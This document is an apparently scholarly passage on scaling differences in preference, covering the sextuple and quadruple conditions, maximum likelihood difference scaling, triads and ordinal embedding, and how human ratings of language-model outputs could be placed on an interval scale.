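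|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab; and if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef | The rater can compare any two differences, and the comparisons never contradict one another by running in a circle |
| Sextuple | If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ | If each of two successive improvements is at least as large as its counterpart, the total improvement is too |
| Quadruple | If ab ≿ cd, then ac ≿ bd | If the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from c to d, then the step from a to c is at least as large as the step from b to d |

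In the sextuple condition, c is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as a. The same order holds for c′, b′ and a′. In the quadruple condition, b is better than a, and d is better than both b and c.

The quadruple condition follows from simple algebra. If Ψ(b) − Ψ(a) ≥ Ψ(d) − Ψ(c), then adding Ψ(c) − Ψ(b) to both sides gives Ψ(c) − Ψ(a) ≥ Ψ(d) − Ψ(b). When the four outputs lie in the order a, b, c, d, the intervals from a to c and from b to d both contain the interval from b to c, so which is longer depends only on the remaining parts, ab and cd.

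### Six outputs and two raters

Suppose a question about a drug has three answers. A gives the wrong dose in muddled prose, B corrects the dose, and C also makes the prose clear. A history question also has three answers. A′ contains two factual errors, B′ one and C′ none. Two raters agree that each improvement to the drug answer is worth 4 and each improvement to the history answer is worth 3, and disagree only about the total improvements from A to C and from A′ to C′.

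| Comparison | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| A to B against A′ to B′ | 4 > 3 | 4 > 3 |
| B to C against B′ to C′ | 4 > 3 | 4 > 3 |
| A to C against A′ to C′ | 8 > 6 | 5.7 < 6 |

The first rater adds up the improvements and satisfies the sextuple condition. Scale values of 0, 4 and 8 for the drug answers and 0, 3 and 6 for the history answers reproduce all three judgments.

The second rater is judging how different the answers are instead of how much better one is than the other. This rater treats accuracy and clarity as separate directions, like east and north, and judges the straight-line distance from A to C, which is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The two history corrections point in the same direction, so they add up to 6. No scale values can reproduce these judgments, because the gap from A to C would have to be smaller than 6 and also equal the sum of two gaps that are each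 larger than 3.

Some distortions are harmless. For example, if large differences feel compressed, so that a gap of 8 seems only a little larger than a gap of 6, the rater still passes because the order of the differences stays the same.

Some raters meet every condition while judging how many times better one output is than another, which could mislead a developer. To such a rater, outputs with qualities of 1, 2 and 4 seem equally spaced, since each is twice as good as the last. The resulting scale is the logarithm of the quality the rater has in mind. Its gaps add up consistently, but a sum of them can favor a different model from a sum of the original differences. A developer can't tell from the judgments alone whether the rater compared ratios or differences, so the instructions have to make clear which is wanted.

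### Can people order differences in preference?

Economists long doubted that preferences contain anything beyond an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, find an early version of this question in a 1909 book by Vilfredo Pareto, who asked whether a consumer can tell which of two changes brings the greater gain in satisfaction. Pareto considered such comparisons too imprecise for science, and he didn't need them because economists could derive their theory of consumer demand from the order alone.

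Oskar Lange tried to build a theory on these comparisons in 1934, but his proof was unsound. Franz Alt gave a sound proof in 1936 by taking comparisons between pairs as basic and stating axioms for them. By then, R. G. D. Allen had objected that Lange's assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and that only introspection, or asking other people about their experience, could support it.

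Baccelli and Mongin separate the sceptics' claim that preferences are only an order from their claim that choices can reveal only an order. Lange rejected the first but did not dispute the second, so he had to rely on people's reports for evidence. That is a serious concession in economics, where choices are the preferred evidence. It matters less for comparing model outputs, since raters' job is already to report their opinions.

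Suppes and Winet rejected the second claim too. They imagined a housewife who has a toaster and a waxer and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the improvement from toaster to waffle iron is presumably larger than the improvement from waxer to blender. She has in effect chosen a waffle iron and a waxer over a toaster and a blender, which is an ordinary choice between two bundles. The method works only if the value of one appliance doesn't depend on which others she owns.

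It would be easy to offer raters the same trade. A rater could see a flawed answer to a medical question and a clumsy poem, each with an improved version, and choose only one to replace. Answers to unrelated prompts probably affect each other's value less than kitchen appliances do.

Reisenzein and Junge report that Mark Machina questioned in 1981 whether people can compare and order differences in preference at all, and that others replied that people do it well and give sensible data. They add their own example, in which three pictures give you barely noticeable, mild and very strong pleasure. Most people would readily say that the step from mild to very strong is larger than the step from barely noticeable to mild. This answers the most extreme form of Machina's doubt, but people who can order very unequal differences may not be able to order similar ones, and their orderings may not satisfy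 the sextuple condition.

### Strength of preference and choices between gambles

Suppes and Winet also described a way to use gambles to compare differences. Suppose x is better than y, and z is better than w. One coin flip gives x or w, and another gives z or y. If people value a flip at the average value of its two outcomes, they will prefer the second flip when Ψ(z) + Ψ(y) > Ψ(x) + Ψ(w), which is the same as Ψ(z) − Ψ(w) > Ψ(x) − Ψ(y).

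But people may dislike risk. A rater might consider a poor, a decent and an excellent answer equally spaced, at 0, 50 and 100, and still prefer a guaranteed decent answer to a coin flip between the other two. The rater might accept the gamble only when the excellent answer has at least a 70% chance. A scale based on these gambles would put the three answers at 0, 70 and 100, making the first step more than twice the second, although the rater judges the steps equal when comparing them directly. Neither judgment is mistaken, because the gambles measure the rater's attitude to risk as well as the spacing of the answers.

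John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of gambles doesn't remove the ambiguity. They proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, we can assign the outcomes utilities whose averages rank the gambles correctly. Baccelli and Mongin explain that these utilities are unique, except for their unit and zero, only because we have decided to rank gambles by averages. This uniqueness therefore doesn't show that the utilities form an interval scale of strength. The person's choices supply only an order of gambles, which other formulas, such as the exponential of the average, represent equally well.

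People's choices about gambles also depend on how they perceive probabilities. Suppes and Winet point out that Mosteller and Nogee's betting experiment can be read as measuring what money was worth to people, assuming they took the stated odds at face value, or as measuring how they perceived the odds, assuming they valued money at face value.

The scale a developer needs depends on the decision. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains reward models on comparisons ranked by strength and cites a result like Suppes and Winet's as justification. The paper's motivating example is an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Strength of preference between outcomes that are certain settles that choice only if the system should be neutral toward risk. A developer who adds up gaps across prompts makes the same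 assumption. A developer who would give up some average quality to avoid rare disasters has to add that caution separately or measure it using preferences between gambles.

### Tests on judgments of emotion

Junge and Reisenzein (2016), in *Metric scales for emotion measurement*, tested the quadruple condition on six emotions. They showed students pleasant or disgusting pictures, surprising or amusing facts, and lotteries that produced relief or disappointment. The facts are the closest of these materials to model outputs because they were short texts, such as one giving the number of trees cut down to print one Sunday edition of the *New York Times*.

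Participants compared every pair of items for an emotion, saying which evoked more of it and how much more, in six steps from "just barely more" to "extremely more". Junge and Reisenzein used these answers to estimate scale values for each person. From the values, they found sets of four items where one gap was clearly larger than another, and checked whether the person's comparisons agreed with what the quadruple condition then requires. To allow for random errors, they also simulated an ideal participant 10,000 times with that person's scale values and noise. A real participant failed if their share of correct answers was below what nearly all the simulations achieved, or was under 50%.

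They then tested the direct ratings that the same people had given each item, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. If both methods measured the same thing on an interval scale, the ratings should have increased linearly with the estimated scale values, apart from noise in the ratings.

| Emotion | People | Passed the quadruple test | Correct answers among those who passed | Of those who passed, ratings also passed |
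|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 37 | 97% | 68% | 44% |
| Disgust | 37 | 81% | 62% | 23% |
| Surprise | 34 | 88% | 65% | 20% |
| Amusement | 34 | 71% | 61% | 46% |
| Relief | 39 | 74% | 59% | 38% |
| Disappointment | 39 | 97% | 67% | 45% |

For every emotion, most people passed, but 59% to 68% correct is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated participants did little better, at 62% to 68%. The coarse scale is part of the reason, because two differences often fell into the same category and the analysis broke the tie at random.

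Junge and Reisenzein usually found no violations beyond what noise would produce. That would be strong evidence if the test reliably caught violations, which they didn't establish. They argue that it probably did because each person supplied many test cases, about a thousand on average for surprise. But all of those cases came from the same 105 comparisons. The relief data suggest that the test can miss violations, since all 39 participants passed the comparison with the simulations, including ten who got fewer than half their answers right. Those ten failed only under the separate 50% rule. The test also couldn't check weak order, because sorting differences into ordered categories rules out circular orderings.

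The evidence against ratings is stronger, because most people's ratings failed the test even though it should have missed many violations with only 9 to 15 items per emotion. The ratings still correlated with the scale values at about 0.8 on average. That might be good enough for a rough scale, but not for determining whether one gap is five or ten times another.

### What a test on outputs would need

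The sextuple condition needs at least three outputs per prompt, and nearly every prompt in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 has only two. A new study could use pairs of prompts like the drug and history questions. Raters would make three quadruple judgments, each time choosing the pair with the larger difference in quality: (A, B) or (A′, B′), (B, C) or (B′, C′), and (A, C) or (A′, C′). If they choose the drug question's pair in the first two judgments, they should also choose it in the third.

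In these judgments, both outputs in each pair answer the same prompt. The quadruple condition would be harder to test with such pairs, because it relates the comparison of ab with cd to that of ac with bd. If a and b answered a medical question and c and d were poems, raters would have to judge how much better a poem is than a medical answer.

Whether the test can catch a rater depends on the choice of outputs. The second rater in the example fails because each drug improvement is only a third larger than each history improvement. If the drug improvements had been worth 5 instead of 4, the straight-line total would have been 7.1, and the same rater would have passed. The most revealing comparisons are between two improvements of different kinds and two of the same kind, with steps of similar size.

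Raters also often make errors when steps are similar, so researchers should simulate both raters who obey the condition and raters who break it. Junge and Reisenzein recommend such simulations but didn't run them. Suppose the noise in each quadruple judgment has a standard deviation of 2 on the scale of the example. The rater who adds improvements would favor the drug question in the third judgment 84% of the time, and the straight-line rater would favor it 43% of the time. Twenty such judgments would usually distinguish the two raters. Each rater would get each of the first two judgments right only 69% of the time, so researchers would also have to repeat those before treating a set of outputs as a fair test.

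## Maximum likelihood difference scaling

The axioms for ordering differences describe a rater whose answers are always consistent. Real raters sometimes give different answers to the same question, and a single contradiction rules out any exact scale. Maloney and Yang (2003), in *Maximum likelihood difference scaling*, handled this by assuming that people compare differences with some random error. Their method, usually abbreviated to MLDS, finds the scale values that make a person's answers most probable. Researchers had already fitted scales to such judgments, for example of loudness, but Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, a guide to the software, note that this earlier work did not model the errors.

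### Showing two pairs

The experimenter starts with stimuli that have a known order and are easy to tell apart, such as shades of grey. Maloney and Knoblauch (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance*, report that most studies use ten or more stimuli and that nobody has systematically tested how well the method works with fewer. On each trial, the observer sees two pairs of stimuli and says which pair shows the larger difference, which is called a quadruple judgment.

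Ten stimuli form 45 pairs, which can be compared with each other in 990 ways. Experimenters usually show only the 210 quadruples in which one pair lies entirely below the other. Each set of four stimuli provides one such quadruple, and ten stimuli contain 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 sets of four. Knoblauch and Maloney justify leaving out the rest by pointing out that if an observer compares greys 2 and 3 with greys 1 and 4, the second pair must differ more because it encloses the first. Anyone who can put the greys in order will get this right, even if they can't compare differences.

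Call the four stimuli a, b, c and d, from lowest to highest. The upper gap exceeds the lower one by

δ = (Ψd − Ψc) − (Ψb − Ψa)

The model adds a random error ε, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The observer picks the upper pair when the decision variable Δ = δ + ε is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(δ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x.

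Suppose four greys have scale values of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the noise σ is 0.3. The lower gap is 0.2 and the upper gap is 0.5, so δ is 0.3, or one standard deviation. The observer judges the upper pair more different with probability Φ(1), about 84%. The observer never doubts which of two greys is lighter, so Thurstone's method could not estimate the scale values. In MLDS, the uncertainty comes from comparing the sizes of two differences that are both easy to see.

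### Fitting the values

A single rate of 84% doesn't determine the scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we can set the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. That leaves the two middle values and the noise unknown, and many combinations of these give 84%. With ten stimuli there are nine unknowns (eight scale values and the noise) and 210 quadruples to estimate them from.

Write R = 1 if the observer picks the upper pair on a trial and R = 0 otherwise. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers together, is the product over trials k of

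Φ(δₖ/σ)^Rₖ × (1 − Φ(δₖ/σ))^(1 − Rₖ)

Suppose the observer in the example sees the same quadruple ten times and picks the upper pair in eight of them. With σ = 0.3, the probability of that exact sequence of answers is 0.84⁸ × 0.16², or about 0.0063. With σ = 0.36, it is about 0.0067, so the higher noise level fits these ten answers slightly better. The software adjusts all the scale values and the noise together to maximize the likelihood over all trials.

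Knoblauch and Maloney show that the same fit can be done as a generalized linear model, a standard kind of regression for which most statistical software has routines. If the order of the stimuli is known, δ is just a sum in which Ψa and Ψd count positively and Ψb and Ψc negatively. Each trial becomes a row with one column per stimulus. With seven stimuli, the comparison of stimuli 2 and 4 with stimuli 5 and 6 becomes

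0, 1, 0, −1, −1, 1, 0

The regression predicts the answers from these rows and returns one coefficient per stimulus. It fixes the noise at 1 and the lowest coefficient at 0, so the highest coefficient equals 1/σ. For the four greys in the example, the coefficients would be 0, 0.67, 1.67 and 3.33. Dividing them by 3.33 gives back the original scale.

### Checking the fit

Knoblauch tested the procedure on himself with 11 scatterplots whose correlations ranged from 0 to 0.98. He judged all 330 non-overlapping quadruples three times, taking less than 12 minutes each time. His scale was almost flat up to a correlation of about 0.3. Above 0.4, it followed the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for.

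Knoblauch and Maloney used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in these values. They used the fitted model to simulate new answers to the same 990 trials, fitted a new scale to those answers, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of each value across the 10,000 scales gives its standard error.

Simulated answers can also be used to check the model. If the model is right, the real observer's residuals (the mismatches between answers and predictions) should look like those of simulated observers. Knoblauch's were mostly in the expected range, but misses in the same direction clustered together more than they did in 98% of simulations. Three of the 990 answers were mainly responsible, and without them the clustering was unremarkable. In these three, he had apparently judged the difference between correlations of 0 and 0.1 to be larger than the difference between 0.3 or 0.4 and 0.9.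 Knoblauch and Maloney suspect slips of the finger or lapses of attention.

Another check uses the sextuple condition (the "six-point condition" in psychophysics). Like Junge and Reisenzein's test of emotion judgments, it compares the observer's record with those of 10,000 simulated observers who have the same scale and noise. Knoblauch's record was more probable under the model than about 85% of the simulated ones.

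The shape of the noise seems to matter little. Maloney and Yang simulated observers with various kinds of noise, fitted all their responses as if the noise were normal, and recovered nearly the same scales. This is an advantage over Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry, where the estimated size of a large gap depends on what we assume about very rare choices.

### Why the noise doesn't distort the spacing

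When people choose between two items, a rate of 50% shows only that the items are equal, and any other rate depends on both the gap between them and the noise. In a quadruple judgment, a rate of 50% shows that two gaps are equal, however noisy the observer is. Doubling the noise in the example from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the rate from 84% to 69%, but the observer still judges the upper gap larger more than half the time.

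Aguilar and colleagues give the general reason, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Frederick Kingdom. If each stimulus evokes a noisy impression, the average difference between two differences depends only on the scale values, and the noise changes the spread around that average. If every impression has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in a quadruple judgment has standard deviation 2s.

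The model assumes that this noise is the same everywhere on the scale, the same assumption that caused errors in Fechner's method. Aguilar and colleagues therefore simulated observers whose noise varies along the scale. They used ten stimuli and the three-item version of the method, with 1,200 trials per run, which would take an inexperienced person about two hours. The simulated scales were either logarithmic or powers of the stimulus intensity, with exponents from 0.33 to 3. An exponent below 1 gives a compressive scale, which flattens as intensity rises, and an exponent above 1 gives a scale that gets steeper. The table shows the typical error in the estimated values, as a percentage of the length of the scale.

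| Noise | Shape of scale | Error with least noise | Error with most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Logarithmic or any power | 0.2–2.7% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Grows with magnitude | Compressive or linear | 0.2–2.4% | 4.6–6.0% |
| Grows with magnitude | Steep (exponent 2 or 3) | 0.7–2.4% | 9.8% for exponent 2, 16.4% for exponent 3 |

The simulations included the two observers for whom Fechner's method had failed, one with a square-root scale and one with a square scale. MLDS told them apart, recovering the square-root scale well but putting the lower part of the square scale too low. Aguilar and colleagues think this happens because the fit uses a single noise level, which is too high for the bottom of a steep scale. The estimated values there can fall below zero, which is at least a sign that something is wrong.

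Aguilar and colleagues consider steep scales rare in basic vision, but one of their two examples is the perceived quality of JPEG-compressed images, and judging image quality is closer to judging text than judging brightness is. Scales for model outputs might well be steep too. In the simulation with an exponent of 3, four of the ten stimuli lie in the bottom 4% of the scale, and the top two are 30% of its length apart. Ten answers to a medical question could have the reverse spacing, with most close together near the top because they differ in style or small details, and one or two far below because they are dangerous. If judgments about the dangerous answers were also the noisiest, the errors could be large.

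When gaps differ greatly in size, even a small error in the scale can be larger than the smallest gap. If a scale is 100 units long, the size of the medical gap in the three-prompt example, an error of 2% of its length is 2 units, which is ten times the style gap of 0.2. MLDS could show that the medical gap is far larger than the style gap, but not whether it is 50 or 500 times as large.

### The dispute over sensitivity

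In 2024, Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli proposed a different way to separate scale from noise. According to Aguilar and colleagues, it relies on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a noisy response reveals a small change in the stimulus. Many scales fit the same discrimination data, so Zhou and colleagues treat people's average ratings of the stimuli as a direct measure of the scale, then work out which noise would make the ratings consistent with the discrimination data. The same type of noise fit best in all five studies they reanalyzed, which covered vision, hearing and taste. They argue that MLDS, much like adding up just noticeable differences, only reflects accumulated sensitivity and so gives no independent estimate of the scale.

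Aguilar and colleagues reply that their simulated observers were equally sensitive but still produced different MLDS scales, so MLDS can't simply be adding up sensitivity. They also object that people's ratings may not be a linear function of their impressions.

The simulations answer the mathematical part of the objection by showing that MLDS recovers the scale if observers compare differences in Ψ. But the simulated observers were programmed to do that. A person who instead judged a difference by how many noticeable steps it seemed to contain would give answers that reflect accumulated sensitivity. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that real observers might not follow the model. They suggest finding a case where ratings and MLDS disagree, then comparing both with people's ability to detect small differences.

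Raters of text could easily make a similar substitution. When asked which of two pairs differs more in quality, a rater may pick the pair whose difference is easier to spot. For example, a misspelt word may be easier to spot than a wrong drug dose. The scale would then measure how noticeable flaws are rather than how much they matter.

### Observers who answer a different question

If MLDS estimates both the scale and the noise correctly, and people rely on the same impressions to detect small differences, the results should predict which small differences a person can detect. Aguilar, Wichmann and Maertens (2017), in *Comparing sensitivity estimates from MLDS and forced-choice methods*, tested this with pictures of tilted surfaces covered in dots. Each of eight people judged 840 triads in about 45 minutes, then spent about three hours on 2,560 trials, saying which of two surfaces was tilted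 more.

The two methods agreed on 78 of 144 detection thresholds, or 54%. In simulations where observers followed the model, the methods had agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement ranged from 94% for one person to 14% for another. For the two people with the worst agreement, MLDS consistently predicted finer discrimination than they showed in the detection task.

This result casts more doubt on the noise estimate than on the spacing. Predicting a threshold requires both, and an error in the noise estimate shifts the prediction even if the spacing is right. The experimenters could reconcile one person's results by assuming that impressions of different surfaces rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, but they know of no way to test that assumption. The model initially fitted the answers of five of the eight people poorly. Adjusting it, partly to allow for lapses and guesses,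 hardly changed the thresholds. The confidence intervals for the scale values were about right, but those for the thresholds were too narrow. Where the scale was shallow, intervals meant to contain the true threshold 95% of the time did so in only 50–60% of simulations.

In earlier work, the experimenters had seen some observers make a more basic mistake, reporting the pair that contained the most extreme slant instead of the pair with the larger difference. To prevent this, they showed each person a few clear examples with the right answers before the experiment.

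Standard checks of fit can miss this mistake. Suppose a rater always picks the pair that contains the best output. When the pairs don't overlap, this is always the upper pair. A scale on which the values double at every step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) predicts the same answers, because each gap on it is larger than any gap that lies entirely below it. The model would fit perfectly and the rater would pass the six-point test without having compared any differences. To catch such a rater, we could include quadruples in which the two outputs in the upper pair barely differ. For example, the upper pair might be an excellent answer and a copy with one misspelt word, and the lower pair a mediocre answer and a dangerous one.

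Reversing the question gives another check. In *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, Shi and Eskew (2023) had people compare two pairs of grey squares at a time, asking which pair was more different in half the sessions and which was more similar in the other half. With only two pairs to choose from, the second answer should be the opposite of the first. The two scales matched for most observers, but for some, the "more different" judgments gave a scale that rose ever more steeply with contrast. A bias toward the pair with the strongest contrast would produce such a scale, although Shi and Eskew suggest only that these people attended to different features under the two instructions. In *Criterion changes might influence the comparison procedure in Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling* (2024), they report that these people's "more similar" scales better predicted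 which small differences the observers could detect.

If the wording of the question can change the results for plain grey squares, it could matter a good deal for text. Raters asked "Which pair differs more?" may consider length, tone and format. "In which pair is the better output better by more?" comes closer to measuring preference strength, but a rater could still choose the pair with the most impressive output.

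### Diminishing returns

MLDS also assumes that a large difference looks as large as the sum of the smaller differences within it. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) consider what happens if it looks smaller, which they call diminishing returns. In their model, a difference d has a perceived size of f(d), where f always rises but may flatten out.

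Such a curve leaves the order of the differences unchanged, so an observer without noise would give the same answers. Teti and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, passing the six-point test doesn't show that small differences add up to large ones.

Compression changes how often noisy observers pick the larger gap. Suppose the perceived size of a gap is its square root and the noise is 0.3.

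| Gaps compared | Larger gap picked without compression | Larger gap picked with compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 84% | 85% |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 84% | 72% |

The standard model predicts the same rate in both rows because the gaps differ by 0.3 each time. If the observed rates are 85% and 72%, fitting the model will shift the scale values to account for as much of the difference as possible. The size of the shift should depend on the number of stimuli. Two equal gaps remain equal after compression, so quadruples with rates near 50% still give the correct spacing. A set of ten well-spread stimuli contains many such quadruples. With only a few outputs, the estimates would depend mostly on rates far from 50%, which compression distorts.

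Teti and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments by adding a curve f to the MLDS scale and checking how many withheld answers each version predicted.

| Experiment | MLDS scale alone | With curve added |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness of patches in complex scenes | Near chance, 59% at best | Slightly above 70% |
| Watercolor illusion, in which a colored outline tints the area inside it | 86% | 76% |
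| Slant | 93% | 64% |

They conclude that diminishing returns are strong for lightness, possible for the watercolor illusion and absent for slant. The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because f can be a straight line, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The fall from 93% to 64% therefore suggests that the fitting went wrong. Better evidence for slant is that the plain model's errors were unrelated to the size of the differences. The near-chance result for lightness is also surprising, because the researchers who collected those data had found that their MLDS scales predicted how people matched the patches.

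The order itself can change if the distortion depends on where a gap lies as well as on its size. Li and Nagai's *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) raises this kind of possibility. MLDS assumes that people judge small and large differences on the same scale, but according to the paper's title, boundaries between color categories matter more when the differences are larger. Raters might treat "safe" and "dangerous" as categories in the same way. Suppose two steps of 3 each look like 3, but the combined gap of 6 crosses from safe to dangerous and looks like 9. Raters will then judge it larger than a gap of 8 made up of two steps of 4, which violates the six-point condition because each step of 4 is larger than each step of 3.

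### Outputs have no given order

According to Maloney and Knoblauch, MLDS works for any stimuli that can be arranged along a physical continuum, such as greys, which an experimenter can order by how much light they reflect before anyone judges them. Ten answers to a prompt have no order from worst to best that is known in advance, and two raters may order them differently.

The order matters for the calculation because it determines the plus and minus signs in the regression. If the analyst has two outputs in a pair the wrong way round, the regression subtracts their gap where it should add it. The alternative is to use the absolute size of each gap, so that

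δ = |Ψd − Ψc| − |Ψb − Ψa|

This works with any order but makes the best fit harder to find. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) warns that the search can stop at values that fit better than all similar ones but are not the best overall. Judgments of difference alone also can't show which end of the scale is good, because reversing the scale leaves every gap the same size.

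We could get the order first by asking raters to choose between the outputs in pairs, then keep only the outputs they rank consistently. That might exclude many ordinary outputs, which often seem close in quality. The remaining outputs would also have to lie along one dimension. If some are more accurate and others better written, a rater may judge how different they are overall, like the rater in the drug example who measured straight-line distance.

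Reading outputs would take much longer than looking at greys. A session of 210 trials on a screen usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. Four outputs of 200 words each take more than three minutes to read, so 210 quadruples would take nearly 12 hours if the rater read every text each time. In practice, raters would soon know the ten texts and judge from memory.

Experimenters can avoid the problem of ordering the outputs by creating the outputs on purpose. Studies of image quality start with one picture and compress it by increasing amounts, on the assumption that more compression looks worse. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) describes the general design, which uses a reference stimulus and a series of increasingly altered versions of it, and extends the design to comparisons between series. For text, we could take a correct answer and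 add one factual error at a time. Raters would judge quality rather than count errors, just as observers in the watercolor experiments judged the tint while the experimenters changed the brightness of the outline.

Thurstone's method fails on this kind of series because raters almost always prefer the copy with fewer errors. That consistency helps MLDS because it confirms the order of the copies. The scale could show, for instance, whether the first error lowers quality more than the fifth, but not how far apart two independently written answers are, which developers usually need to know.

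## The method of triads

Difference scaling also works with three items instead of four, a version psychophysicists call the method of triads. They use the same name for two other tasks with three items. The table gives each task's question and a noiseless observer's answer, where d(i, j) is the perceived distance between items i and j.

| Task | Question | Answer without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring gaps | Items a, b and c run from worst to best. Is the step from a to b larger, or the step from b to c? | b to c, if Ψc − Ψb > Ψb − Ψa |
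| Distance from a reference | Which of i and k is farther from the reference r? | k, if d(k, r) > d(i, r) |
| Similarity | Is i more similar to j or to k? | j, if d(i, j) < d(i, k) |

The rules for references and for similarity have the same form, but researchers use them differently. A reference is usually a fixed item, such as an undamaged photograph, and researchers measure how far other items fall short of it. In similarity judgments, any item can take any role, and researchers use the answers to place all the items in a space that may have several dimensions.

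### Comparing neighboring gaps

With noise, the observer picks the upper gap when

(Ψc − Ψb) − (Ψb − Ψa) + ε = Ψa − 2Ψb + Ψc + ε

is above zero. Each trial becomes a row in the regression with weights of 1, −2 and 1, and the rest of the fit works as it does for quadruples. Eleven stimuli give 165 triads, half the number of non-overlapping quadruples. Knoblauch and Maloney report that, for the same number of judgments, triads and quadruples give scales with about the same variability and equally little bias.

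This is surprising at first, because using the same item twice makes the comparison noisier. As in Thurstone's Case V, we assume that each momentary impression X of an item has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent impressions add, and doubling an impression quadruples its variance.

- Quadruple: Xd − Xc − Xb + Xa has variance σ² + σ² + σ² + σ² = 4σ²
- Triad: Xc − 2Xb + Xa has variance σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ²

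The middle item belongs to both gaps. If b seems one unit better than usual, the lower gap grows by one and the upper gap shrinks by one, so the difference between them changes by two. When one gap is larger than the other by 2σ, the observer picks the larger gap 84% of the time in a quadruple but only 79% in a triad. If the observer formed a fresh impression of b for each gap, the variance would be 4σ², the same as in a quadruple.

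The double weight also has the advantage that a triad locates its middle item more precisely than a quadruple does, although it locates its outer items less precisely. Moving b by one unit changes the comparison by two, so noise of 2.45σ in the comparison amounts to only 1.22σ in the position of b. In a quadruple, the noise amounts to 2σ for each item. The total information, measured as one over the variance and summed over the items, is the same for both. This fits Knoblauch and Maloney's result, but their result doesn't test the calculation, because their model puts the noise in the comparison and not in the separate impressions.

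Whether triads or quadruples require less reading depends on the aim. If outputs are 200 words long, a rater reads 600 words for a triad and 800 for a quadruple. Placing outputs on a scale takes about the same number of judgments with either design, so triads save a quarter of the reading. Finding out which of two particular gaps is larger takes 1.5 times as many triads as quadruples, so the rater reads 900 words with triads for every 800 with quadruples. Raters can't use triads to compare gaps that don't share an item, so triads alone can't test the six-point condition.

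### What a reference adds to a choice

Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, use a formula from 1988 for the probability that an observer judges k to be farther than i from r. It assumes that all three impressions are noisy:

P = Φ(u)Φ(v) + (1 − Φ(u))(1 − Φ(v))

where u = (Ψk − Ψi)/(√2 σ) and v = (Ψi + Ψk − 2Ψr)/(√6 σ).

The formula works because k is farther than i from r exactly when Xk − Xi and Xi + Xk − 2Xr have the same sign. The first expression is an ordinary comparison of k with i, and the second is the comparison of neighboring gaps, which has variance 6σ².

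The position of the reference determines whether P depends mainly on comparing two gaps or on comparing the two items directly. Suppose that i, r and k have scale values of 0, 2 and 6, with σ = 1. The observer almost never confuses i with k, so Φ(u) is almost 1 and P is almost equal to Φ(v), or 79%. The observer is comparing the gap between i and r with the gap between r and k. Now suppose that the reference is at 0 and the two items are at 6 and 7. Φ(v) is almost 1, so the reference has almost no effect on P, which is 76%, as Thurstone's model predicts for a direct choice between the two items.

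Studies of image quality usually use the second arrangement, with the undamaged original as the reference. Men and colleagues therefore analyze the answers as pairwise choices. Seeing the original may help people notice damage, but the scale still comes from how consistently they choose, and it has the weaknesses of any Thurstonian scale.

### From similarity to positions

*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) traces the idea of judging similarity in threes to Carl Stumpf in the late 1800s. The psychologist Warren Torgerson turned it into a full procedure in the early 1950s, in work that includes *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*. He first applied Thurstone's reasoning to distances instead of items, using how often people judge one distance larger than another to estimate how much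 larger it is. He then estimated a constant to add to all the distances, and finally worked out how many dimensions the items need and where each item lies.

The constant is necessary because the judgments give only differences between distances. Suppose the distances AB, BC and AC come out as −1, 0 and 2. If we add 3, they become 2, 3 and 5, and the items lie on a line because 2 + 3 = 5. If we add 4, they become 3, 4 and 6, which form a triangle and need two dimensions. Adding 2 would give 1, 2 and 4, which is impossible because 1 + 2 is less than 4. The constant therefore affects the number of dimensions and the ratio of one gap to another. Men and colleagues mention another criticism, which is that Torgerson assumed normally distributed distances even though a distance can't be negative.

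Computer scientists now usually skip the intermediate distances. In ordinal embedding, a program moves points around until the distances between them agree with as many of the answers as possible. One version, stochastic triplet embedding, sets the log-odds that an observer judges j more similar to i than k is equal to the difference between the two squared distances. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to squared distances. Because of the squaring, an observer under this model would tell distances of 1 and 2 apart 95% of the time, and distances of 3 and 4 apart 99.9% of the time. But if large differences look compressed, as they seem to for lightness, distances of 3 and 4 would be harder to tell apart than distances of 1 and 2.

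Ordinal embedding is attractive for model outputs because it needs no prior order of the items, and it also needs fairly few judgments. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* gives a rough rule of n × D × log₂ n judgments for n items in D dimensions, or about 570 for 50 items in two dimensions. An older method that first sorts all the distances would need about 12,570. In tests on simulated and real data, embedding worked as well as MLDS when the scale was one-dimensional and rose steadily with the stimulus, and it also handled scales that didn't.

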